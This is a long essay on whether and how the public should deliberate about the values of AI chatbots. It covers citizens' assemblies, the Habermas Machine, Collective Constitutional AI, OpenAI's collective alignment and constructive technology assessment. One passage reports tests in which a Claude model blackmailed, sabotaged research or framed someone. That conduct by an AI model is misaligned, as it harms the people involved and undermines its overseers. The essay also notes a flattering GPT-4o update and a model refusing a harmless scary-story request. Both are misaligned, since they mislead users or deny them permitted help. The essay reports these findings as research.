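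One defense of that hope is that crowds judge better than experts. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and judges independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is one of the things people were unsure about.

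The other defence, the argument from legitimacy, does not depend on good results. Steingrüber and Baum think its best version concerns coercion. It would have to show that a model's values can coerce users, that such coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix the problem, and that deferring to experts would not. The first claim is hard to establish when the model only gives advice, since users can close the chat.

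Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, rely instead on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of domination. People are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable power in return. That describes the position of the daughter caring for her father better than coercion does. Nobody forces her to take a chatbot's advice, but a company can change overnight what millions of carers hear, and she has no similar power over the company.

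Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people care about being heard. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm did not make it seem fairer, but letting people discuss and change its results did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people valued having a voice, or perhaps they found the original division hard to improve. The finding is a warning too, because a company could make people feel heard by holding assemblies that change nothing.

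### Objections to public deliberation

Companies differ from governments in ways that weaken both a company's duty to be neutral and any duty to follow a citizens' assembly. Citizens can still deliberate about laws that bind companies, as they do about food labels, and a company can promise to follow an assembly's advice. Beyond what the law requires, though, the public can only ask for a say in a model's values.

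Few customers can see the leanings of the models they choose between, which weakens the argument by supporters of markets that competition already gives people a choice. The public could decide what companies must disclose about these leanings, which would help users choose for themselves.

There is some evidence that citizens can learn enough to deliberate about a model's values. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that studies of deliberative forums consistently find that participants learn relevant facts and change their views in response to evidence. People without technical training have also helped to redesign an algorithm. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how patients, advocates and experts rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients and doctors praised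 the resulting formula, which had ten variables. But the process took 20 years, which is far too long for chatbots that are replaced every few months.

Citizens can judge how a model should treat people without knowing how to train one, but they might choose a rule that no training method can make it follow. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that citizens and experts could share the work, for example by having the public list the relevant reasons and experts add any that are missing. This gives considerable power to whoever writes the citizens' briefing papers. If the company that developed the model writes them, it may leave out the tests in which the model did badly.

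In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues against wider participation in decisions about AI. He says it answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and a poor remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that already make and carry out decisions.

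Wielinga and Buijsman reply that existing laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that the public had agreed to replace translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants, to reduce the burden on poorer people, and would have them oversee AI rather than do unpaid design work. They believe a process in which disadvantaged groups have real influence would help correct injustices, but concede there may be better ways to do so. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but reject eight common arguments against it as misconceptions.

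The charge of duplication is fairly weak here, since few laws address how a chatbot should weigh a career against caring for a parent. The charge of short-sightedness is stronger, because an assembly might spend three weekends on what a chatbot tells the daughter and never discuss paid respite care, which would probably help her more. This risk is a good reason to let participants widen the agenda and to hold few assemblies about chatbots.

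### Moral and ethical questions

Habermas's own distinction between moral and ethical questions raises a more basic difficulty. In his terms, a moral question is about what is equally good for everyone, such as whether a company may deceive its customers. People can hope to settle it by argument, because each can examine a proposed norm from everyone else's position. An ethical question is about what is good for me, or for us, given who we are and who we want to be.

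The nun's question about her vows is ethical in this sense. Other people can help her answer it, and may show her that she has been deceiving herself. But the answer depends on her own history and commitments, so it would not bind the novice in the next room. Similarly, a hundred citizens could settle whether a chatbot may lie to the accountant, but not whether love matters more than promotion. If a majority wrote its answer to that second question into every model, it would impose its own way of life on others, as Rawls feared.

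In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley draws a similar contrast. In a pluralist democracy, shared rules stop Christians from forcing other people to go to church. A "homogenizing" democracy tries to discover the good values that the majority supposedly holds and organise all of society around them. A public that wanted to stay pluralist could still decide a good deal.

Disclosure is the easiest case because the founder and the nun both have reason to want to know how a chatbot ranks ambition and devotion, even though they would use the information differently. The public could therefore agree to make companies test for such leanings and publish the results, without having to agree on which is better.

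Limits can also rest on moral reasons, if those reasons concern a wrong rather than a way of living. For example, everyone has reason to reject a chatbot that invents facts to keep a user from leaving her job. But not everyone could accept a ban on ever advising someone to cut off a relative, because it would deny that advice to a woman whose brother beats her.

The public could support a range of models, for instance by requiring large companies to allow the community versions that Laukkonen and colleagues imagine. It could justify this on the grounds that everyone has an interest in pursuing their own idea of a good life, though it could not promise that every version would be equally good or popular.

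Defaults are a harder case because most people never change them, so a default favours some ways of living. Yet a model still has to answer when a user has chosen no settings, and if the public doesn't set the default, the company will. The public has a better claim than the company to set it when people can defend the default without ranking one way of living above another, and when users can easily change it.

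A public should mostly not deliberate about the favoured values themselves. Habermas allowed a political community to deliberate about what kind of community it wants to be, as long as it respects everyone's rights. So a town might reasonably commission a chatbot for its carers' service that speaks warmly of looking after one's parents. This does not extend to a product with users on every continent, because they do not share a way of life.

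Such users may not even share an idea of deliberation. Zaghouani (2026) explains in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* that the Arabic *shura*, or consultation, involves religious and communal authority that "deliberation" does not. Frederic Schaffer found in his fieldwork in Senegal that Wolof speakers use *demokaraasi* to stress solidarity and collective security more than a choice between candidates. The organisers of a global assembly would have to favour one tradition before the discussion began.

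Critics have also questioned where Habermas drew the line between justice and the good life. Seyla Benhabib, among other feminist philosophers, objected that theories of justice had treated care within the family as a private matter of the good life. Yet whether a son or a daughter looks after their ageing mother affects which of them can earn a living, so care is also a question of fairness. The distinction is therefore more useful for testing the reasons people give than for ruling topics out of discussion.

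### Should a chatbot raise family duties?

The hundred-member assembly can apply this test. Suppose that by the second day its members have drafted three rules for how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about a career move.

Under the duty rule, the chatbot reminds users that they have duties to their families. The rule's supporters say people neglect these duties and later regret it. But the rule depends on the claim that adults owe their relatives something that should weigh against a career, and the woman who lost her university place has good reason to dispute that. Even if all of the original seventy still wanted the rule, they would be spreading their own answer to an ethical question through a service meant for everyone.

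Under the question rule, the chatbot asks whether the move would affect anyone who depends on the user. The rule rests mainly on a moral reason, because the mother needs care whatever anyone thinks of ambition. The user can answer "no" and carry on. Still, the question could distress someone whose violent father depends on her. It could also favour staying if the chatbot asks people who want to leave about their relatives but never asks people who stay what they are giving up. A fair version would have the chatbot ask both questions.

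Under the attention rule, the chatbot must properly consider anyone the user mentions as important to the decision. It would have to say more about the accountant's partner than a sentence about visits. This is the easiest rule to defend, because the accountant brought him up herself. The rule would not cover the man's mother if his sister never mentioned her.

The assembly could legitimately recommend the attention rule for everyone and the question rule as a default that users can switch off. If a minority still opposed the question rule, a majority vote could reasonably settle the matter, since the losers could still switch the rule off in their own conversations. The assembly should reject the duty rule as a general default, though a religious group could offer it openly to members who want it.

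The assembly's members would also need evidence about what the rules do. The company could send the model dilemmas that differ only in whether the user is a man or a woman, and check whether it questions women more about care. If so, the rule would be reinforcing an old division of labour even though its justification is fair, and the assembly should meet again to change it. The question rule would probably also lead a few more people to stay at home. Any rule would have some effect of this kind, and this one at least lets users weigh the considerations themselves.

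### When a model mediates the discussion

Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. To hear from a hundred thousand people, organisers would need help reading and combining the responses, and a language model is the obvious tool. But a model that gives little weight to personal ties might also give little weight to complaints that models neglect such ties.

The best-known attempt to use language models in this way is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in 2023 and described in 2024. In small groups, people privately wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements (for example, 32), and another predicted how each person would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule then used the predicted rankings to pick the top statements. Participants ranked those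 statements themselves, wrote criticisms of their favourite, and ranked a set of revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided than they began. A separate virtual assembly, demographically representative of the country, produced similar results.

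According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the machine's first statements reflected minority views in proportion to their support, and its revised statements gave them extra weight. Yet Sharoff reports that people's own positions tended to move towards the majority. A dissenter could therefore see her objection included in the final statement even as fewer people agreed with her.

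The researchers built the machine on Chinchilla, which is now long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model would draft. The design still shows where a bias could enter, and only its voting rule was open to inspection. A language model generated the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. Participants could choose only among the machine's drafts. The predicted rankings might also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

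Suppose half of the family-duties assembly believes that caring for a parent can be worth giving up a career. All 32 drafts might say that people deserve support to pursue their careers while meeting their family responsibilities. Nearly everyone could endorse that, but it omits the belief that care may be worth the sacrifice. Participants could not restore that belief by voting, because none of the drafts included it.

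*Towards Automating Deliberation?* by Palomo Hernández criticises the design for overvaluing agreement and reducing people to writing and rating opinions in private. Participants never spoke to one another, so nobody had to answer the woman who lost her university place. Seeking agreement is especially unsuitable for ethical questions, where a clear account of why people disagree may be more useful than a sentence they can all accept.

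Later tests found that models also leave people out when they summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had another 4,500 people judge summaries of them. It used these judgements to train an automatic evaluator, then used the evaluator to test 18 models. The models tended to under-represent minority positions. The evaluator's scores correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48, where 1 is perfect), so the size of the problem is uncertain. Scores from general-purpose models matched people's even less well, so organisers cannot simply use a second chatbot to check the first one's summaries.

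*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of summaries of European Parliament debates, distinguishes leaving a group out from misstating its position. The woman in the assembly would notice if a summary misquoted her, but if it omitted her, most readers would never know she had spoken.

Some people may also stay away if AI runs the discussion. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea rather than its results. Still, a debate about chatbots' values that put off sceptics would lose some of the people whose views are most needed.

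### Keeping models out of the decision

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions. Their main reason is that democracy has to give losers grounds to accept defeat. Someone who loses a majority vote can see how she lost, but if a model produces a "consensus" she dislikes, she can't inspect how the model reached it, and running the model again might give a different result.

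They also oppose using models to predict how absent citizens would vote. Even accurate predictions would treat people's preferences as fixed, so people would lose the chance to change their minds after meeting someone who disagrees. A model could have correctly predicted seventy votes for the duty rule on the first morning, but if the assembly had relied on that prediction, it would never have found the alternatives.

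Lazar and Manuali do see a role for models in informal public debate, such as helping people find information, translating and simplifying text, and moderating online discussion. They also see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots, where the stakes are lower than in lawmaking. That seems right for questions such as how formal a chatbot should sound. But using a model to help people deliberate about a model's values is harder to justify than they allow, because the tool's own bias may be the subject under discussion.

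Enríquez and colleagues are more hopeful about large-scale deliberation with AI, but they too want models to support people's judgement without reaching conclusions for them. They would use models to prompt reflection, summarise contributions and keep discussion civil. Keeping models in this supporting role is difficult, because a summary of ten thousand comments largely determines what people discuss next.

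Banning models altogether would also exclude people, such as those who need a translation or a simpler text. A reasonable compromise would be to let models translate and simplify, have people write the options, and decide by a vote that anyone can count. Organisers could link every sentence of a machine-made summary to the comments it is based on, and publish the comments that no sentence covers. They could also have two models with opposite leanings summarise the same comments. If one summary emphasises ambition and the other care, people should read the comments and write that part of the summary themselves.

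## What public exercises have changed in models

Suppose the hundred-member assembly adopts the attention rule, which requires a chatbot to properly consider anyone the user mentions as important to the decision. The accountant will get a better reply only if someone turns the rule into text or examples for training a model, and the model then follows it in situations the assembly never discussed. The exercise can also fail earlier, if its organizers invite the wrong people, ask the wrong questions or lose disagreements when they combine the answers.

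Developers and researchers have tried parts of this process since 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, went furthest. They had Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. With support from that programme, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman interviewed people about their values and mapped which values those people considered wiser (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). Meta used Fishkin's deliberative polling in a forum on chatbots.

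OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers the first seven rounds of its Global Dialogues, in which the organization asks people around the world about AI every other month.

| Exercise | People | What they did | Question closest to the good life | Measured change in a model |
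|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Proposed rules and voted | Common good or individual liberty | Less social bias, fewer political opinions |
| Moral graph | 500 US adults | Talked to a chatbot, then judged other people's values | What to tell the parent of a boy who won't do his homework | None, as the study trained no model |
| Meta's 2023 forum | About 1,500 people in four countries | Discussed in groups | Whether chatbots may seem human | None published |
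| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked replies and gave reasons | None among the disagreements it reported | None reported |
| Global Dialogues | Over 6,000 people in 70 countries | Answered questions and gave reasons online | How AI is changing daily life | None reported |

Only Meta's forum clearly had people talk to one another. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its dialogues deliberation, and its website collects people's reasons as well as their answers, but typing a reason is easier than defending it to someone who disagrees. None of the exercises included a question about how a chatbot should weigh a career against a partner. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth Global Dialogue, which moved further from that topic to how to share the wealth AI creates.

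### Who is invited

Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which their recruitment firm's tools did not cover. They also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted nonsense answers. The filter would have excluded someone like the accountant's partner if he had never thought about chatbots, even though a chatbot's advice to the accountant could change his life.

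A random sample of a thousand people will usually give an average within about 3 percentage points of the truth, however large the population. Critics sometimes object that a thousand people cannot speak for a country, let alone the world, but the main problem is that the samples are not random. OpenAI required participants to read English, which it admits introduced a bias, and about a third of them lived in the United States.

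A thousand people are also too few for comparing countries. The other two-thirds of OpenAI's participants came from 18 countries, an average of roughly 37 people per country. Even a random sample of 37 could easily be wrong by 16 percentage points. So the exercise could not reliably show whether Kenyans and the Dutch want different things from a chatbot, which matters if ideas of the good life differ between cultures.

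### What people are asked

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on general rules, such as that an AI should respect human autonomy. They saw no examples of a model's behavior, and Huang and colleagues accept that examples would have helped. Two people could both vote for that rule even if one wanted the chatbot to leave the accountant's priorities alone and the other wanted it to question whether those priorities were really hers.

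OpenAI instead asked each participant to read between 5 and 20 prompts, rank four possible replies to each and explain their choices. Participants never reviewed the Model Spec as a whole. They could see exactly what they were judging, but someone then had to guess the general rule behind their rankings. A participant who prefers the reply that mentions the accountant's partner first may care about partners, or may just like the reply's tone.

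Klingefjord and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. Participants chose one of three prompts, about abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They told a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. If someone gave a slogan, the chatbot asked about a time when they had lived by that value and what they had paid attention to then. It summarised the answers in a "values card". On abortion, one card might call for looking for ways to support the woman's own choice, and another for helping her find someone with more life experience to talk to. Such cards give a model much better guidance than a single word like "freedom" or "tradition".

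In all three exercises, the organisers decided what participants would discuss. Huang and colleagues gave participants 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They explain that in pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed rules outside the exercise's scope. Participants also added so many statements of their own that the starting ones probably made little difference to the result. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria for judging replies but could not add prompts, so a carer, for example, could not ask how ChatGPT talks about ageing parents.

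People also cannot choose a reply they are not shown. If a developer shows the accountant four replies that all put the job first, her ranking will reveal which style she likes, but not that she wanted more about her partner. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the usual ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences, and introduces a dataset, Meta's Community Alignment, designed to capture more of them. OpenAI's exercise partly avoided this problem because three of the four replies to each prompt were meant to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer.

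### How the answers are combined

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements. Software sorted people into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. In an invented example, 70% of participants fall into one group and 30% into another. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree that chatbots should bring up family duties, about 85% of all participants support the statement, but it scores only 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60) and fails. A statement that 87% of each group supports scores 0.76 and passes.

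*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since either group can block a rule that the other strongly supports. But the formula protects only the groups the software finds. If nuns and monks made up 1% of each group, all of them could oppose a rule without noticeably lowering its score.

The formula also favours rules that hardly anyone could oppose. Klingefjord and colleagues single out "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which entered the constitution but gives a model almost no guidance. The two statements closest to the accountant's dilemma, both supplied by the researchers themselves, said that an AI should put the common good above individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The exercise therefore did raise a question about how to live, but its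 voting rule excluded both statements because people disagreed about them.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue against averaging people's values because values suit people's circumstances, and an average of the values of a parent and someone single may suit neither. They also argue that an average gives no extra weight to what people have learned. The moral graph therefore records which of two values participants consider wiser in a given situation. Participants read a short story, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second.

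The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to. Suppose many people think that listening to a child is wiser than punishing him, and a few think that finding out why he hates school is wiser still. Finding out why he hates school then gets some of the support for listening, even from people who never compared the two.

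With 500 participants, the process produced 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which each value counted as wiser than another in the loop. When participants saw where their own value had been placed, 89% considered the position fair. The method may also give weight to experience. A value called "informed autonomy", common among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers included more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted votes instead. This evidence is thin, because it concerns a single value that came up in about 13 of those women's conversations.

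The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the result. If it tends to favour growth, it might write a better story about a woman who learns to put her career first than about one who learns the opposite. A simple check would be to show another group the same pair of values with the story reversed.

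### How the result becomes a rule

Before training a model on the public's statements, Huang and colleagues had to merge duplicates and reword the statements as instructions for choosing between two replies. They limited the public constitution to 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing one, to reduce the risk that training would fail. The final public version had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

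But the public constitution has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. One favours replies that respect autonomy, and another favours those that help communities flourish together. The first could justify a reply that encourages the accountant to follow her ambitions, and the second could justify one that dwells on the people she would leave behind. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle these conflicts, so its existing leaning could decide them. They say that such trade-offs need much more attention in future.

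OpenAI already had a specification, so it looked for places where the public disagreed with it. People ranked a set of replies, and a version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to the specification. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate agreement with the specification, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

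OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposals. In one, a model searched the disagreements for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the public's rankings. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher, unlike the automated method, noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

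Staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. OpenAI calls this review "deliberation", but only its employees deliberated. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. A participant who ranked a reply highly because it mentioned the accountant's partner could therefore have helped to justify a rule about friendliness.

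### Whether the model behaves differently

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so any systematic difference between them came from the public's rules. Their method, Constitutional AI, has a model choose between pairs of replies according to written principles, then uses those choices for further training. The two models did about equally well at maths and language, and people found them equally helpful. On a test of stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

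On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model also gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow people's rules more closely while giving answers less like theirs, so anyone who judged the exercise by how well the model's opinions matched Americans' would probably have mistaken a success for a failure.

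Other effects were probably unintended. The public's constitution included a principle favouring the least scary reply. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote one. Most people who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary probably weren't thinking of requests for scary stories. Similarly, a rule about taking family seriously might lead a model to lecture someone who has good reason to avoid her family.

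The researchers picked examples like this to highlight differences, and they had no way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution overall. *C3AI* (2025) says nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. It also cites work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, but specific principles gave finer control. If a public wants the accountant's partner to get more than a sentence, it may therefore need to write a specific rule saying so.

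### How far value training carries over

A model has to follow even a specific rule in cases beyond those used to teach it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic's research on preventing blackmail by its models. In its tests, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases. Anthropic trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well, but the rate only fell to 15%. When the training replies also included explicit reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

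Anthropic achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text by using different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These examples looked much less like the tests, yet the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution was important. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

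This suggests that a written document can influence behaviour through examples of advice, which is encouraging for public exercises, and that an assembly should record its reasons as well as its votes. A developer could use the story of the woman who lost her university place to write examples explaining why a chatbot should ask about dependants without lecturing people about duty. But training that teaches a model to refuse blackmail in new situations might not teach it to weigh a job against a partner, because good advisers could disagree about that.

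The principles behind a rule also need to be written down. Li and colleagues found that identical examples can teach a model different values depending on which specification it was trained on first. If an assembly supplied only example answers, the developer's specification would influence how the model applies them to new cases.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Some kinds of training carry over well, but developers can't assume that a particular kind will. A developer that adopted the attention rule should therefore train the model on job offers, then test it on questions about retirement, emigration and religious vows.

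Developers could also check real conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 of them and reduced thousands of values to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Comparing models on such scales before and after a public exercise would show whether the exercise had changed how they respond to real users. To study ideas of the good life, developers would need a scale that runs from achievement to care for others. They would also have to allow for changes in what users ask, since a model could seem to become more caring just because more people had started asking about their parents.

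### Keeping disagreement

Suppose 100 people face the accountant's choice. Sixty want a reply that mostly discusses the job, and forty want one that mostly discusses the partner. Training on ratings can turn this modest majority into near-unanimity. The training makes replies that people prefer more likely, and a setting called β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If both replies were equally likely at first, the standard method gives these odds of the job reply after full training:

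odds of the job reply = (60 / 40)^(1/β)

The model gives the job reply 60% of the time with β = 1, 69% with β = 0.5, and 98% with β = 0.1. Developers set β mainly to improve the model's writing while keeping it coherent, so they may nearly eliminate the minority's answer without deciding to.

Researchers who want to keep the disagreement have proposed three main approaches, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named in 2024. A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model adopts the view a user asks for. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in the population would. This is how they would treat the 100 people, compared with always giving the majority's answer:

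| Approach | What the model does | People who get the reply they want |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Always gives the job reply | 60 |
| Several views | Makes the case for both | Nobody exactly, but everyone sees their own view |
| Steerable | Follows each user's setting, with the job reply as the default | 100 if everyone chooses a setting, 72 if 30% of each group do |
| Matching the spread | Gives the job reply 60% of the time, at random | 52 on average |

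Matching the population's spread serves individuals worst, because it often gives people the answer they didn't want. Of the 60 who want the job reply, 36 get it on average, and of the 40 who want the partner reply, only 16 do. But the model still gives both answers, which could matter if chatbots tend to make people's values more alike. This approach would suit a model that predicts how a population will vote. When the accountant asks for advice, though, the answer depends on chance, and she might get the opposite one if she asked again.

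Answers with several views suit people who are unsure, such as the novice nun, but the developer still has to decide how much space each view gets. The original reply to the accountant covered both sides very unevenly. The developer could instead give them equal space, split it 60% to 40%, or follow whatever her message suggests. The attention rule partly answers this question, so a model that shows several views still needs a rule like it.

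Steering works well for people who know what they want and say so, but everyone else gets the default. A steerable model may also end up telling people only what they already believe. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* treats the ability to represent different preferences as a step towards better methods, and does not recommend steering models to every preference. It would be sensible for models giving personal advice to show more than one view by default and let users ask for fewer.

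Klingefjord and colleagues would first ask whether the 60 and the 40 really disagree. Perhaps most of the 60 are thinking of a recent graduate with a new boyfriend, and most of the 40 of someone who has been married for twenty years. If so, both groups might accept a rule that gave a different answer in each case. This would remove some apparent conflicts, but not those between people who rank love and work differently for the same situation. The moral graph leaves such conflicts unresolved, and they suggest handling them with separate personalised models or a vote.

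### Participation without power

The most serious criticism of these exercises is that participants had no power over the result. Anthropic's experiment trained a research model. The company's current constitution, which Anthropic calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, credits many people inside and outside the company and several Claude models. The public has no way to overrule that document. At OpenAI, proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

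OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That overstates an exercise in which a thousand people rank replies and employees decide how to respond. Huang and colleagues are more careful. They acknowledge that invoking democratic legitimacy carries responsibility, and they avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

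OpenAI has a reasonable defence of its internal review. Participants ranked replies to specific prompts, without necessarily considering what would happen if millions of people got similar replies. They might approve of a reply that argues forcefully for a political party without realising that a rule allowing such replies could also allow someone to run a mass manipulation campaign. Adopting whatever people preferred would be irresponsible. But participants missed these risks partly because they weren't asked to discuss them. OpenAI itself says that future exercises should give people more context and more time to deliberate.

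Consultation can also have some effect without formal power. OpenAI released its data and described the changes it rejected as well as those it adopted, so outsiders can judge its reasons. The disability principle reached a model that many people used. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, which reviews the organisation's work in 2025, warns that defaults that companies set privately become global rules and that outsiders still have little leverage they can use.

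A company could give participants some power without handing over control. Before an exercise began, it could promise either to adopt any rule that passed a stated level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing within a fixed time. Afterwards, it could show participants replies from the retrained model and ask whether the model now behaves as they intended. This would take fairly little work for the attention rule. The company could show the hundred members fifty dilemmas like the accountant's, with the old and new replies side by side in random order, and ask which reply takes the people in the user's life more seriously.

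## Constructive technology assessment applied to language models

By the time the assembly's hundred members compare old and new replies, the company has already made many choices without them, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether it asks a question before giving advice, and which user reactions will train the next version. Any of these choices could affect how the chatbot weighs a job against a partner. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) brings users, critics and other affected people into the design of a technology while its makers can still change it.

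Technology assessment began in the United States Congress as expert advice to politicians about the effects of new technologies. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, complains that the experts were poor at predicting how people would respond. Later assessments included citizens, but still took place after engineers had finished their designs. The Dutch government called for a new approach in a 1984 memorandum, and in 1986 it set up an assessment office, now the Rathenau Institute. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) grew out of the office's early work. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes CTA as a shift from assessing the impacts of technologies to broadening how people design, develop and introduce them.

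| Method | Who does the assessing | What they might do about a life-advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert technology assessment | Specialists | Predict its effects and advise parliament |
| Consensus conference | A small panel of citizens | Question experts and publish conclusions |
| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that makes or uses it | List likely harms and ways to reduce them |
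| Value-sensitive design | Designers, who consult the people affected | Identify values such as privacy and design for them |
| CTA | Developers together with users, critics and regulators | Argue about the design and revise it |

These methods overlap. In 1993, for example, the Rathenau Institute had 15 lay people question experts about transgenic animals for three days. According to Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, an event like this counts as CTA only if it focuses on influencing design. Value-sensitive design is the method most similar to CTA, but its practitioners usually start with values they want a product to support. In CTA, participants work out what they want as they go, which suits a chatbot whose users disagree about what a good life is.

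### The Collingridge dilemma

CTA responds to a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Technologies become harder to change partly because people adapt to them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups form around a technology, with an interest in keeping it, and obstruct efforts to control it. Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users attached to the old model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

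The dilemma can still apply to chatbots, even though a company can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon. Within three days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, OpenAI began withdrawing it, but that fault was obvious. If a chatbot slowly taught people to think of staying in Leeds as settling, the company could correct the chatbot quickly, but people would still hold that view.

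Collingridge recommended making decisions that are quick and easy to reverse, keeping several options available, and looking for mistakes even after a technology is in use. For a chatbot, this is a reason to try a new rule as a written instruction before training it into the model, and to keep the previous version running for comparison.

### The procedure

Arie Rip, Haico te Kulve and others developed a version of CTA for nanotechnology, which had many promised uses and few products. Te Kulve's work on food packaging is an example of this approach.

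The assessors begin by mapping the people and organisations involved. They visit laboratories, conferences and planning meetings until they understand who depends on whom. In food packaging, producers and retailers hesitated to invest in nanotechnology and waited for others to act first, because they didn't know whether consumers would accept it or how governments would regulate it.

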